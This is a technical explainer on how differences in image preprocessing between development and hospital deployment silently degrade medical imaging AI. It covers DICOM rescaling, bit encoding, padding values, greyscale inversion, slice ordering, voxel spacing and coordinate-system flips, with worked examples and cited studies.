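# Preprocessing differences between development and deployment as a cause of silent failure in medical imaging AI

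## What preprocessing does and why a mismatch raises no error

Medical imaging AI takes a scan, such as a CT, an MRI or an X-ray, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease, the position of a lesion, or the outline of an organ or tumour. Most current systems are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of labelled scans. A network cannot take a scan in the form a hospital stores it. It needs a fixed-size array of numbers, and preprocessing is every software operation that turns the stored scan into that array.

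Developers preprocess images to train a model, and the hospital that later uses the model preprocesses its own images, often with different code. A preprocessing mismatch exists when the model runs on images prepared differently from its training images. *DeepNeuro* (2018), which describes an open-source toolbox for brain imaging, warned that slight differences of this kind can lead to "catastrophic prediction failures", and gave this as a reason for standardizing preprocessing.

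### From the archive to the network input

Take a patient with a suspected brain haemorrhage who has a head CT. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, which keeps them in DICOM, the standard file format and protocol for clinical images. A DICOM file holds pixel data and a header of descriptive fields. As Muschelli (2019), in *Recommendations for Processing Head CT Data*, explains, one file usually contains a single slice of the head, typically a grid of 512 × 512 pixels. To turn a folder of such files into a network input, software typically works through these steps:

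1. It decompresses the pixel data, which many archives keep in JPEG or JPEG 2000 form.
2. It decodes the resulting bytes into integers, the stored values, using header fields that give the number of bits per pixel and whether the integers can be negative.
3. It converts each stored value to Hounsfield units (HU), the CT intensity scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000.
4. It sorts the slices by position and stacks them into a volume.
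5. It resamples the volume, which means that it computes image values on a new grid by interpolation, so that every scan has the same voxel spacing (the distance in millimetres between neighbouring sample points).
6. It applies a window, an intensity range outside which it clips all values. A window with centre 40 and width 80 keeps 0 to 80 HU, and all bone becomes 80.
7. It normalizes the result to the numerical range that the network expects, often 0 to 1.

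The conversion to HU uses two numbers from the file header, the rescale slope m and the rescale intercept b. The current edition of the standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), defines the output as m × stored value + b. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 1089 becomes 65 HU. According to Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK*, CT files need this step because they commonly store unsigned integers, which cannot represent negative numbers.

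Between stacking and resampling, many research groups save the volume as NIfTI, a file format that stores a whole volume with a short header. Dhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) did this in *Application of Machine Learning to Automated Analysis of Cerebral Edema* for head CTs of about 512 × 512 × 32 voxels, with each voxel measuring roughly 0.42 × 0.42 × 5 mm. Their converter calculated the distance between slices from the slice positions because scanners fill in the slice-thickness header field inconsistently.

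The later steps are not standardized, even for one body part. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) resamples to 1 mm in every direction, crops or pads the head to a cube of 224 voxels per side, and then shrinks the cube to 96 per side. *A Non-contrast Head CT Foundation Model for Comprehensive Neuro-Trauma Triage* (2025) uses a spacing of 1 mm within a slice and 4 mm between slices. Intensity windows also vary. *Deep Slice Interpolation for Reducing Through-Plane Anisotropy and Noise in Head CT* (2026) keeps −20 to 107 HU, while *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) keeps −100 to 300 HU and then normalizes with the mean and standard deviation of the training set.

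Scaled to between 0 and 1, a voxel of fresh blood at 65 HU becomes 0.81 with a window of 0 to 80 HU, 0.67 with −20 to 107 HU, and 0.41 with −100 to 300 HU. Each value is correct for a network trained with that window.

The order of the steps also changes the array. *CT-VDETR* (2026), a detector of abdominal injuries, clips intensities before resampling, while the 1 mm head CT model described above resamples first. Suppose the window is 0 to 80 HU and a new grid point falls midway between brain at 40 HU and skull at 1000 HU. If linear interpolation comes first, it gives 520 HU, which is then clipped to 80. If clipping comes first, it reduces the skull to 80 HU, and interpolation then gives 60 HU, which is in the range of fresh blood. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications in prostate cancer research* (Masoudi, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) treats the order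 of the steps as part of the method.

### Why the program does not stop

Let x be the stored scan, g the trained model, and f_dev and f_dep the preprocessing used in development and in deployment at the hospital. Training adjusts the parameters of g until g(f_dev(x)) agrees with the labels, but the hospital runs g(f_dep(x)). If the two pipelines produce the same array from a scan, the developers' test results carry over to it. Otherwise, g receives an input it was not fitted to.

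Software can easily check whether an array has the right shape and number type, but an array from mismatched preprocessing usually has both. A network built for three channels of 96 × 96 × 96 decimal numbers receives an array of that form whichever window produced it. The network's multiplications and additions work for any finite values. A classifier with two outcomes typically ends with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1, so even an array of zeros gets a score. A segmentation network, which outlines structures, likewise assigns a label to every voxel.

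A mismatch does raise an error when it changes the image's shape, and a program that stops gets someone's attention. For example, some hospitals tilt the scanner to protect the eyes from radiation, which skews the volume. dcm2niix, a widely used DICOM-to-NIfTI converter, corrects the skew, but Muschelli notes that the correction may pad the slices, which can cause trouble for algorithms that require 512 × 512 pixels.

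A silent failure is a wrong or degraded output produced without an error message or warning. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, describes silent failures as more common in machine learning than in other systems. In one example, a data table in the company's app store went six months without an update. Nothing broke during that time, but refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%.

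A model's confidence may not reliably warn of errors on unusual input. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested nine confidence scores on four biomedical tasks, and no score reliably prevented silent failures, which they define more narrowly as wrong predictions made with high confidence. They changed the brightness of images, added blur, distortion or noise, and also held back images from other clinical sites or with other kinds of lesion. On chest X-rays, they used the simplest score, the highest class probability, to remove the least confident cases progressively, and averaged the error rate over the cases that remained at each stage. This average was 15.3% on unaltered images and 18.6% on altered ones. In one lung CT example, brightening the image reduced the contrast around a malignant nodule and made it look benign.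 A wrong window can alter contrast in a similar way, although the study did not test preprocessing pipelines.

Most models are built without a check on their input, so a developer who wants a warning has to add one. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes BoneXpert, a product that estimates bone age and rejects images outside its own limits. This check kept large errors very rare and rejected no more than 0.4% of images.

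### How the two pipelines come to differ

Development often starts from files that somebody has already converted. Teaching sites publish head CTs as JPEG images, which Muschelli notes have lost both the Hounsfield units and the pixel dimensions. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors* converted each CT series into one NIfTI file. *Multi-instance Learning as Downstream Task of Self-Supervised Learning-based Pre-trained Model* (2025) windowed head CTs before saving them as PNG, using the window width from the DICOM header when available. Two scans in such a collection may therefore have different windows, and the PNG files do not record the difference.

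Hospitals send images as DICOM, so somebody has to write new code that reproduces the conversion used in development, and that person may know little about it. According to *Highdicom*, a paper on a Python library for DICOM, the developer often receives no technical specification and does not know where the model will run.

Rewriting research code for a product can also introduce differences. Google advises engineers to share code between training and live use, and to avoid writing the two in different programming languages. Even tools that should do the same job can produce different results. In *Ensuring Reproducibility and Deploying Models with the Image2Radiomics Framework*, Tixier, Lopez-Ramirez and colleagues (2025) used two programs, C3D and PyRadiomics, for what should have been the same resampling. A model retrained on the substitute program's output classified 21% of patients differently,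 and the researchers could not say exactly why.

Published papers do not always describe preprocessing fully. Many show head CTs with only the brain remaining, but Muschelli found that the removal method is not always disclosed. Even a reported step can be misread. The windows for the head CT model with 1 mm spacing are listed as (40, 80), (80, 200) and (600, 2800), and those for the model with 4 mm between slices as 0 to 80, −20 to 180 and −800 to 2000 HU. If the first set of pairs means centre and width, the two models use identical windows. A programmer who took (40, 80) for lower and upper limits would clip most normal brain tissue to black.

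Pipelines that match at first can later differ. A library update may change a default setting. An archive, or a router that forwards scans between hospital systems, may recompress the images or rewrite the headers. Headers can be wrong even in widely used research data, such as the chest CT collection CT-RATE. Pipelines can also differ in which output file they use, because dcm2niix writes both a tilt-corrected and an uncorrected volume, and a script can pick up either.

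The model g can also give different predictions for an identical array. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) found disagreements between predictions when only the software framework or the graphics processor configuration changed. This problem is related to preprocessing mismatch but needs a separate test.

A preprocessing mismatch changes f but leaves the scan x the same, so it can occur even at the hospital that supplied the training scans, and an engineer can remove it by correcting code. A new scanner or a different patient population changes x itself. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) analyses such changes as dataset shift and sample selection bias.

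### Two experiments that answer different questions

Studies of preprocessing mostly report one of two measures. For classifiers, it is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For segmentation, it is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines A and B as 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), a single network reached median Dice scores of around 0.9 on data like its training data and usually scored lower on data from elsewhere.

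A study can use these measures in two experimental designs. The first, a matched comparison, changes a preprocessing step in both training and testing. It compares two pipelines, each with its own model, and helps a developer choose between them. A study needs the second design, a test-time change, to measure a mismatch. This design keeps the trained model fixed and alters preprocessing only at testing.

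A hypothetical example shows how much a preprocessing mismatch can change a model's output. Suppose that normal brain measures 20 to 45 HU and fresh blood 60 to 80 HU, and that a model reports a haemorrhage if any voxel inside the brain exceeds a learned threshold. If the training images use a window of 0 to 80 HU, scaled to values from 0 to 1, the model learns a threshold of 0.65, which corresponds to 52 HU. If they use a window of −100 to 300 HU, it learns a threshold of 0.38, which also corresponds to 52 HU. The two models perform equally well when each receives images prepared with its own training window, since both detect every haemorrhage. But if the model trained on the narrow window receives images prepared with the wide one, its threshold of 0.65 corresponds to 160 HU. No blood reaches that value, so the model misses every haemorrhage.

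The AUC would not reveal this. If the score is the value of the brightest brain voxel, the wide window lowers all scores but keeps their ranking, so the AUC stays at 1 while the model goes from detecting every haemorrhage to detecting none. In real networks, a mismatch can also change the ranking, but a stable AUC alone does not show that decisions at a fixed threshold are safe.

Tixier and colleagues ran both designs on one model, a classifier that detects pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours from ten numerical features of a CT scan. They trained it on 176 patients, tested it on 94, and altered the pipeline in nine ways.

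| | Model kept fixed (test-time change) | Model retrained (matched comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with the original pipeline | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AUC across the altered pipelines | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Largest share of patients classified differently from the original | 45% | 28% |

The lowest AUC, 0.71, came from leaving out the window while keeping the model fixed, and the model then detected only 52% of the tumours. The team acknowledges that nobody is likely to forget the window entirely. The AUC of 0.73 is more worrying because it came from simply letting PyRadiomics use its default interpolation method. Retraining recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that some of the altered pipelines also discarded useful information. With 94 test patients, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The classifier was built from decision trees, which may be more sensitive to small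 changes in their inputs than other models are.

*ML-EXray* (2021), a study of models running on phones and similar devices, did the same kind of test on neural networks outside medicine. It kept trained image classifiers fixed and introduced one faulty preprocessing function at a time, such as a wrong resizing method, colour order, number range or image orientation. Faulty preprocessing had a smaller effect on segmentation and text sentiment analysis than on image classification.

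A study of file formats tests for a mismatch only if it trains a model on one format and tests it on another. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reported worse validation results after converting mammograms to 8-bit PNG, and a recovery with 16-bit PNG. It used the converted files for both training and validation, so the result concerns lost grey levels and cannot predict how a model trained on PNG files would perform on a hospital's DICOM files. *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* did test for a mismatch, using microscope images of tissue. It tested each trained model on original images and on DICOM-converted copies, across 64 training scenarios. Most predictions did not change, but performance differed significantly in a few scenarios.

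## Reading pixel values from DICOM files

A DICOM file stores each pixel as a pattern of bits. Header fields determine which number the pattern represents and what that number measures. Ignoring one of these fields, or applying it twice, usually raises no error.

### Header fields that define a stored value

In 2019 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a competition on detecting intracranial haemorrhage in head CTs. moarshy (2021), a blogger who worked through the programmer Jeremy Howard's notebooks on the competition data, printed the header of one slice. These fields affect its pixel values:

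| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bits Allocated | 16 | Each pixel takes up 16 bits in the file |
| Bits Stored | 12 | Only 12 of them hold the value, which allows 4,096 different values |
| High Bit | 11 | The value sits in bits 0 to 11 |
| Pixel Representation | 0 | The integers are unsigned and run from 0 to 4095 (1 would mean signed) |
| Rescale Slope | 1 | Multiply the stored value by 1 |
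| Rescale Intercept | −1024 | Then add −1024 |
| Photometric Interpretation | MONOCHROME2 | Low values are dark |

If Pixel Representation were 1, the same 12 bits would run from −2048 to 2047. Signed numbers use the upper half of the bit patterns for negative values, so an unsigned reading turns −1000 into 4096 − 1000 = 3096. A program that mistakes signed data for unsigned still reads values from 0 to 2047 correctly, but it turns negative values into large positive ones.

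According to NEMA, the slope and intercept convert manufacturer-dependent values into manufacturer-independent ones. Some files use a lookup table instead, but the standard does not allow both. The intercept on CT scans is often −1024, though 0 and −1000 also occur. For multi-energy CT, NEMA recommends −1024 for 12-bit images and −8192 for 16-bit images. Code that always subtracts 1024 would therefore convert a stored value of 8232 in one of these 16-bit images to 7208 HU instead of the correct 40 HU.

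That shortcut may fail more often in future. NEMA describes 16-bit storage as increasingly preferable because some scans need a wider range of values. Sharp reconstruction settings can produce values below −4000 HU, and titanium can reach 15,000 HU.

### Which software applies the rescale

pydicom is a Python library for reading DICOM files. As pydicom's *Working with Pixel Data* explains, its `pixel_array` attribute decompresses the image and returns the stored values. A programmer who wants HU has to pass the array to another function, `apply_modality_lut`. If the header has neither rescale numbers nor a lookup table, pydicom returns the array unchanged. A file that has lost its rescale fields therefore passes through this step as if the conversion had worked.

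The usual DICOM reader in ITK, a widely used image analysis toolkit, relies on a library called GDCM. Kitware explains that this reader applies the slope and intercept while loading the file. SimpleITK, a simplified interface to ITK, does the same. Reading the pixels therefore gives stored values in pydicom but HU in SimpleITK.

The number type can also change on reading. In *SimpleITK incorrectly identifies DICOM pixel type*, forum user mherron asked why SimpleITK loaded 16-bit files as 32-bit integers. Another member traced this to GDCM, which calculates the range of values that the header allows. With unsigned 16-bit storage and an intercept of −1024, that range is −1024 to 64,511, which neither signed nor unsigned 16-bit integers can hold. The actual values spanned only about 21,000, so signed 16-bit integers could have held them.

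highdicom, the Python library mentioned earlier, applies more of the header by default. According to highdicom's *Pixel Transforms*, it first looks for a real-world value map, a newer DICOM field that converts stored values to physical units. If there is none, it applies the rescale and inverts MONOCHROME1 images. It leaves out the display window unless the programmer asks for it. A programmer can also make a conversion compulsory, and highdicom then raises an error if the header lacks the necessary numbers.

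The real-world map and the rescale can give different numbers for the same pixel, even in a correct file. For multi-energy CT images that show the tissue's effective atomic number, NEMA recommends a rescale slope of 1, in units of one hundredth, and a real-world slope of 0.01. A stored value of 742 then becomes 742 through pydicom's rescale function and 7.42 through highdicom's default. A network trained on values in one scale cannot use values in the other.

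NIfTI files have their own slope and intercept fields, which the Python library nibabel applies when its `get_fdata` method loads a volume. The result is correct only if the converter filled in those fields correctly or converted the values itself. *Hu units, slope and intercept in nifti images*, a forum thread, describes a lung CT collection in which this went wrong. Two files had a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which suggested that their values were already in HU, but one ranged from 0 to 4095 and the other from −2000 to 2481. The user then found that the original dataset had an intercept of −1024. Subtracting 1024 from every file would have been unsafe because the second file already contained negative values and may have been in HU.

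The person who answered said that any DICOM-to-NIfTI converter should preserve the slope and intercept, and recommended dcm2niix because it also handles scanner tilt. A converted CT is simple to check if the scan includes air, because air should measure about −1000 HU.

### What a wrong conversion does to a CT scan

In a scan with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, brain tissue with a stored value of 1064 measures 1064 − 1024 = 40 HU. For this scan, the next table shows the values of four materials after the correct conversion and after three faulty ones. The number after each arrow is what the network receives if the pipeline uses a window of 0 to 80 HU and scales it to values from 0 to 1.

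| Conversion | Air (stored 24) | Fat (stored 924) | Brain (stored 1064) | Skull (stored 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1000 → 0 | −100 → 0 | 40 → 0.5 | 1000 → 1 |
| Intercept left out | 24 → 0.3 | 924 → 1 | 1064 → 1 | 2024 → 1 |
| Intercept applied twice | −2024 → 0 | −1124 → 0 | −984 → 0 | −24 → 0 |
| Result kept as an unsigned 16-bit integer | 64536 → 1 | 65436 → 1 | 40 → 0.5 | 1000 → 1 |

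If the intercept is not applied, brain tissue gets the values of bone, so the whole head appears white and the air around it appears the grey of normal brain tissue. If the intercept is applied twice, brain tissue gets values close to those of air, and the head appears black. In both cases a haemorrhage has the same value as the tissue around it, so no network could detect it.

The last row shows wrap-around. An unsigned 16-bit integer cannot be negative, so a result below 0 continues from the top of the range, and 24 − 1024 = −1000 is stored as 65,536 − 1000 = 64,536. Most of the brain keeps its correct value, so this fault is harder to see in a quick check, but air in the sinuses and fat in the scalp turn white. The fluid around the brain measures only slightly above 0 HU, so image noise can push some of its pixels below 0 and turn them into white specks near where blood collects.

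pydicom's rescale function avoids wrap-around because it returns 64-bit decimal numbers. In ITK the programmer chooses the number type. ITK's *DICOM*, a page of its documentation, gives the example of a 12-bit unsigned file with an intercept of −1000, which needs a signed type after conversion. The page treats a wrong type as the likely cause when users complain that their pixel values have changed.

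A change of library can cause the intercept to be applied twice. Suppose a research pipeline reads files with pydicom and then subtracts 1024. If an engineer replaces pydicom with SimpleITK and keeps the subtraction, every value is 1024 too low. An old ITK fault could have had the same effect. According to Kitware, ITK versions before 4.6.0 did not apply the slope and intercept when writing DICOM files. A file could therefore contain HU values but keep the original intercept of −1024, and the next program to read it would subtract 1024 again.

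Anyone who looked at the network's input would notice most of these faults at once. In a hospital, though, radiologists look at the scan in their own viewer, which does its own conversion, so the image looks normal. A missing intercept makes no difference in pipelines that use no window and subtract each scan's own mean, because the subtraction cancels it out.

### Wrong intercepts in the RSNA haemorrhage data

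Moarshy's rerun of Howard's notebooks shows that a major public dataset included images with faulty headers. The training set contained 333,443 unsigned 12-bit images, 417,048 signed 16-bit images and 2,312 signed 12-bit images. The unsigned images should have had an intercept of about −1024, but some had an intercept near 0, and their most common pixel value, which belongs to the background, was around 3000.

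Howard guessed that these images originally held signed numbers and that something had relabelled them as unsigned. Background air at −1000 would then wrap around to 3096. With an intercept near 0, software would treat that air as far denser than cortical bone, which moarshy puts at 500 to 1900 HU.

The repair code adds 1000 to every stored value, subtracts 4096 from any result of 4096 or more, and sets the intercept to −1000. Air stored as 3096 becomes 4096, then 0, which the intercept converts to −1000 HU. Brain stored as 40 becomes 1040, which the intercept converts to 40 HU, so tissue values that were already correct do not change. The repaired images looked normal, which supports Howard's guess but does not establish how the fault arose.

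The fault was rare. The intercepts in the unsigned group had a standard deviation of 19.9, so at most about 160 of the 333,443 images could have had an intercept above −100. An error in so few images hardly changes a model's average score, which may be why a team could do well without correcting it. In the blog post *Data Prep*, mcgenergy read the second-placed team's code and concluded that its rescaling probably suffered from these anomalies.

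In the same figures, about 34% of the signed 12-bit images showed a haemorrhage, compared with 13% of the unsigned 12-bit images and 15% of the 16-bit images. If preprocessing leaves a visible trace of the encoding, a network could learn to use that trace as a sign of haemorrhage. The trace would not indicate haemorrhage at a hospital whose scanners encode images differently.

### Padding values

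A CT scanner reconstructs a circular area, but DICOM requires a rectangular image. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) describes how devices fill the space outside the circle with a value that does not occur in the real image. The header field Pixel Padding Value records this value, and Pixel Padding Range Limit can extend it to a range. Viewers use these fields to leave the padding out of the normal greyscale display. Software that reads the pixel array without using these fields returns the padding values along with the real image data.

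The padding value is a stored value, so software should check for it before applying the rescale. If a scanner pads with −2000 and the intercept is −1024, the padded corners become −3024 HU after the rescale, far below air.

The value −3024 appeared in the data for LUNA25, a 2025 competition on lung nodules in CT scans. In *The HU value (-3024) in the mha file should be -1024*, biointell.felon (2025) reported a scan whose values ran from −3024 to 2221 HU, with none between −3024 and −1024. Bogdan Obreja, one of the organisers, replied that −3024 is usually a background placeholder from file conversion. He recommended replacing it with −1024 but left the decision to participants, and the organisers did not re-upload the data.

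Clipping everything below −1000 HU removes this difference, but scaling each scan from its minimum to its maximum does not. With that scaling, soft tissue at 40 HU in the reported scan becomes (40 + 3024) / (2221 + 3024) = 0.58 with the placeholder and (40 + 1024) / (2221 + 1024) = 0.33 without it. A model developed on the uncorrected files with this scaling would therefore receive scans with much darker soft tissue from a hospital whose software replaces the padding.

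### MRI and PET scaling

On CT, rescaling converts pixel values to a unit that all scanners share. MRI intensities generally have no such unit, and programmers do not always agree on whether to apply the rescale values in an MRI header. A commenter in the issue tracker of dcm4che, an open-source DICOM project, describes this decision as difficult and gives MRI scans with rescale values added by Philips as an example. pydicom's `pixel_array` ignores these values and SimpleITK applies them, so switching libraries can change the brightness of a Philips scan. The same commenter points out that the standard does not allow software to rescale some X-ray angiograms before windowing.

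PET measures how much radioactive tracer collects in tissue, in becquerels per millilitre (Bq/mL). The tracer can be far more concentrated in one slice than in the next, and Kitware notes that PET files therefore often have a different slope for each slice. Suppose a slice through a tumour peaks at 30,000 Bq/mL and a slice through healthy tissue at 3,000, and the scanner stores both peaks as 30,000. The slopes are then 1 and 0.1. Code that ignores the slopes, or applies the first slice's slope to the whole volume, makes the healthy slice as bright as the tumour. Scaling the whole volume afterwards cannot undo this, because the error differs between slices.

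A NIfTI header has only one slope and one intercept for the whole volume, so when slopes vary within a volume, the converter has to apply them itself. In *Rescale slope and rescale intercept information on a Nifti image*, a user asked whether the values in PET scans that 3D Slicer had converted to NIfTI were in Bq/mL. The user no longer had the DICOM files. The person who replied had not checked the code but was almost certain that 3D Slicer applies the slope and intercept and then discards them. If so, nobody can fully confirm the unit from the NIfTI file.

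Many PET models use standardized uptake values (SUVs), which require a further conversion. The SUV is usually the tracer concentration multiplied by the patient's weight and divided by the injected dose. The reply in the thread warned that software can calculate SUVs in different ways, and that a user may not be able to tell which method produced a file.

### Inverted greyscale

Under NEMA's definitions, an image's lowest value should appear white if its Photometric Interpretation is MONOCHROME1 and black if it is MONOCHROME2. MONOCHROME1 occurs mostly in X-ray images. Software can convert a 12-bit MONOCHROME1 image to the MONOCHROME2 convention by replacing each unsigned stored value v with 4095 − v. highdicom does this by default when there is no real-world map, but pydicom's `pixel_array` does not. A pipeline that uses highdicom and one that uses pydicom can therefore produce a positive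 and a negative of the same X-ray.

*Bad interpretation of photometric interpretation "MONOCHROME1"* (Jodogne, 2020) records that Orthanc, an open-source DICOM server used in hospitals, once made the same mistake of treating MONOCHROME1 and MONOCHROME2 as synonyms. Jodogne reported the fault in March 2017 and fixed it that June. His two sample images show why software should not guess from the background whether to invert an image. Both had a white background in the raw data, but one was a MONOCHROME1 chest X-ray that needed inverting, and the other was a MONOCHROME2 image whose background was meant to be white.

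Zafari, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MammoClean*, found reversed intensities in about 23% of the images in VinDr-Mammo, a public set of 20,000 mammograms from Vietnam. The background was bright and the breast dark, which is how MONOCHROME1 files look if software ignores the header field. The team found these images by comparing the intensities at the left and right edges, which works only if the software knows which side the breast is on.

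They also inverted the images of 30% and then 60% of patients in another mammography set, and trained networks to recognise cancer. Performance fell noticeably as the share of inverted images rose. The paper presents this as the effect of training on corrupted data, so the result does not show what happens when images are inverted only at test time.

### The bone-age stress test

A University of Maryland team tested inversion on a fixed model, a 16Bit algorithm that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and won an RSNA competition in 2017. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reported the results from a conference, and RSNA's model card (2024) lists the team's 2024 paper.

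The researchers used 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from a collection not used to develop the model. They rotated and flipped the images, changed brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted the pixels, and added the marker that radiographers use to show left or right. On unaltered images, the model's error did not differ significantly between the two collections. Developers often take good results on outside data as a sign that a model is ready for use.

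Every kind of change except the added marker significantly increased both the average error and the share of clinically significant errors, which are errors that would change the diagnosis. The team could count the latter only in the outside collection, since the competition images came without the children's actual ages. Turning the images upside down had a large effect:

| | Unaltered images | Rotated by 180° |
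|---|---|---|
| Average predicted bone age | 135.2 months | 97.8 months |
| Average error | 6.9 months | 45.2 months |

The rotated images also led to 30% more clinically significant errors. AuntMinnie's report supports the claim that inverting pixels harmed this model, but it gives no separate figure for the size of the effect. A representative of 16Bit asked how often such changes occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the study, agreed that some were extreme but said that rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon and that milder changes also caused errors.

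*Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the published paper, lists the team's recommendations, which include more varied training data, image quality thresholds and a check for inputs unlike the training images.

*Iterations on a Classic* (2024) trained a new bone-age network on extensively altered X-rays and applied the same kinds of alteration during testing. The network's average error was 5.6 months, compared with the 6.8 months published earlier for the competition winner. The result suggests that a network can learn to tolerate changes its developers anticipate, but it does not measure the effect of a mismatch between training and testing.

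## Slice order, orientation and voxel spacing

Even when every slice of a head CT has correct Hounsfield units, the assembled volume can be distorted. To build the volume, software has to put the slices in order, work out how far apart they are, and record which side of the array is the patient's left. A 3D network depends on the slice order and spacing, although a network that processes one slice at a time can ignore them.

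### Putting slices in order

Two DICOM header fields locate a slice in the patient. Image Position (Patient) gives the coordinates of the slice's first pixel in millimetres. Image Orientation (Patient) holds six numbers that describe two directions. NIPY's *Defining the DICOM orientation* explains that the first three give the direction in which the column index increases, and the last three the direction in which the row index increases. A programmer who confuses the two directions swaps the image's rows and columns.

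If r and c are these directions and p is the position, the cross product n = r × c is perpendicular to the slice. The dot product d = p · n measures how far along n the slice lies. Sorting by d puts parallel slices in the correct order, whatever their orientation.

In an ordinary axial scan, n is (0, 0, 1), so d equals the z coordinate, which runs from feet to head. A Philips Labs guide to preprocessing CT images therefore sorts slices by z in descending order, with the head first. This shortcut fails on a sagittal MRI, whose slices run from one side of the head to the other. With r = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, −1), n is (−1, 0, 0), so d depends only on x. Every slice has the same z, so sorting by z cannot put them in order.

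If the development code sorts slices from head to feet and the hospital's code sorts them from feet to head, the network receives every scan upside down.

File names are a poor guide to slice order because alphabetical sorting puts "slice10" before "slice2". Instance Number, the header field that numbers images in a series, is safer, but the numbers can run towards the head in one scan and towards the feet in another. In the forum thread *Volume orientation (dcm vs nii.gz)*, a user of the viewer 3D Slicer found that the first slice came from opposite ends of the body depending on the file format. Someone warned in reply that no rule works for every DICOM series, because slices may cross or share a position.

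### Spacing and slice thickness

Slice thickness is the depth of tissue that contributes to one image. Spacing is the distance between neighbouring slices, and software should calculate it from the differences in d.

Slice thickness and slice spacing often differ. Zhack, in *Spacing irregularities*, compared a competition's description of its whole-body PET scans with the files. The description listed thicknesses of 3.27, 3 and 5 mm, but the files of 251 patients had a spacing of 2 mm. An organiser explained that the slices overlapped, so the centres of slices 3 mm thick could be 2 mm apart. A program that used the 3 mm thickness as the spacing would make these patients appear 50% too tall.

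Recorded positions can also contain small errors. The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) published pairs of full-dose and simulated low-dose CT scans that came from different reconstruction tools, and some slice positions differed by nearly 0.5 mm between the two. TCIA notes that the shift mainly affected people who used the pairs to train machine learning algorithms. A network that learns to turn a low-dose image into a full-dose one could learn the shift too.

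Some files don't record the true voxel spacing. UESTCLWH (2022), in *Voxel Spcing*, asked the organisers of a CT competition why every scan had a spacing of 1 mm. They replied that the files lacked the true values and software had filled in 1 mm, but that this would not affect detection because the annotations used pixel coordinates. That holds as long as training and test files have the same fault. A hospital's scans record their true spacing, so a pipeline that resamples to 1 mm would change their shape but leave the competition scans unchanged.

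### Missing slices, mixed series and tilted scanners

If one slice is missing from a scan with 5 mm spacing, a program that assumes equal spacing places the slices on either side of the gap 5 mm apart instead of 10 mm, which shifts everything beyond the gap by 5 mm. If a folder contains two reconstructions of the same scan, sorting by position interleaves their slices, so the volume alternates between two kinds of image and contains some positions twice.

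3D Slicer warns users when the gaps between slices are unequal. In *Understanding CT Image spacing and Acquisition geometry regularization*, manjula quoted such a warning, about gaps of 0.6 and 0.3, and asked how large a difference one could safely ignore. *DICOM image series irregular z spacing* describes a skull scan with large gaps at slices 5, 105 and 205, apparently because somebody had joined three separate scans. Slicer can correct for such gaps by moving each slice to its recorded position, but a script that simply stacks the pixel arrays doesn't correct for them.

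A tilted CT scanner skews the stack of slices. If the scanner tilts by 20° and the table moves 5 mm between slices, the slices lie 5 × cos 20° = 4.7 mm apart, and each is offset by 5 × sin 20° = 1.7 mm from the one before. Over 30 slices the offset grows to about 50 mm, so a program that stacks them squarely produces an image in which the head leans. dcm2niix corrects the tilt and, according to a reply in *NIfTI header conversion to Hounsfield units*, also handles slices of unequal thickness, which are common in CT.

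The correction can get lost later. NIfTI has two orientation fields, qform and sform, and only sform can describe a skew. If a converter leaves the pixels unchanged and records the skew in sform, a program that reads only qform will load the head skewed again.

### RAS, LPS and left-right flips

Medical software uses two main coordinate systems, each named after the directions in which its axes increase. DICOM and ITK use LPS (left, posterior, superior), and NIfTI uses RAS (right, anterior, superior). In both systems, left and right are the patient's left and right.

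| System | x increases towards | y increases towards | z increases towards | Point 40 mm left, 10 mm forward and 20 mm up from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPS | Left | Back | Head | (40, −10, 20) |
| RAS | Right | Front | Head | (−40, 10, 20) |

Converting between RAS and LPS coordinates means changing the signs of x and y. The same letters also describe the order in which a file stores its voxels. A NIfTI file may store them in any order, because its header contains a matrix that converts array positions into RAS coordinates. The first array index increases towards the patient's left in an LAS file and towards the right in an RAS file, so LAS and RAS files of the same scan contain mirror-image arrays even though both files are correct.

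Most networks receive the voxel array without the affine matrix that records its orientation. If the training files were all LAS and the hospital's converter writes RAS, the network receives every scan mirrored left to right unless the pipeline first converts all scans to one orientation.

Faults in software and headers can have the same effect. According to *BUG when reading mha file with AnatomicalOrientation*, ITK's MetaImage reader ignored the orientation given in the file and always assumed LPS. An RAS file would then be flipped both left to right and front to back. Somebody would probably notice a face pointing the wrong way, but if they corrected only the front-to-back flip, the left-right flip would remain.

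The letter codes also cause confusion. In *GetDirection and GetOrigin for SimpleITK C# implementation*, a forum member explained that the segmentation program ITK-SNAP names the side each axis starts from, so its RAI is the same as DICOM's LPS. A programmer who thought RAI gave the directions in which the axes increase would reverse all three. NGFF's *RFC-4*, a proposal for describing axes in an imaging file format, adds that R can stand for "right" or "rostral", which means towards the nose.

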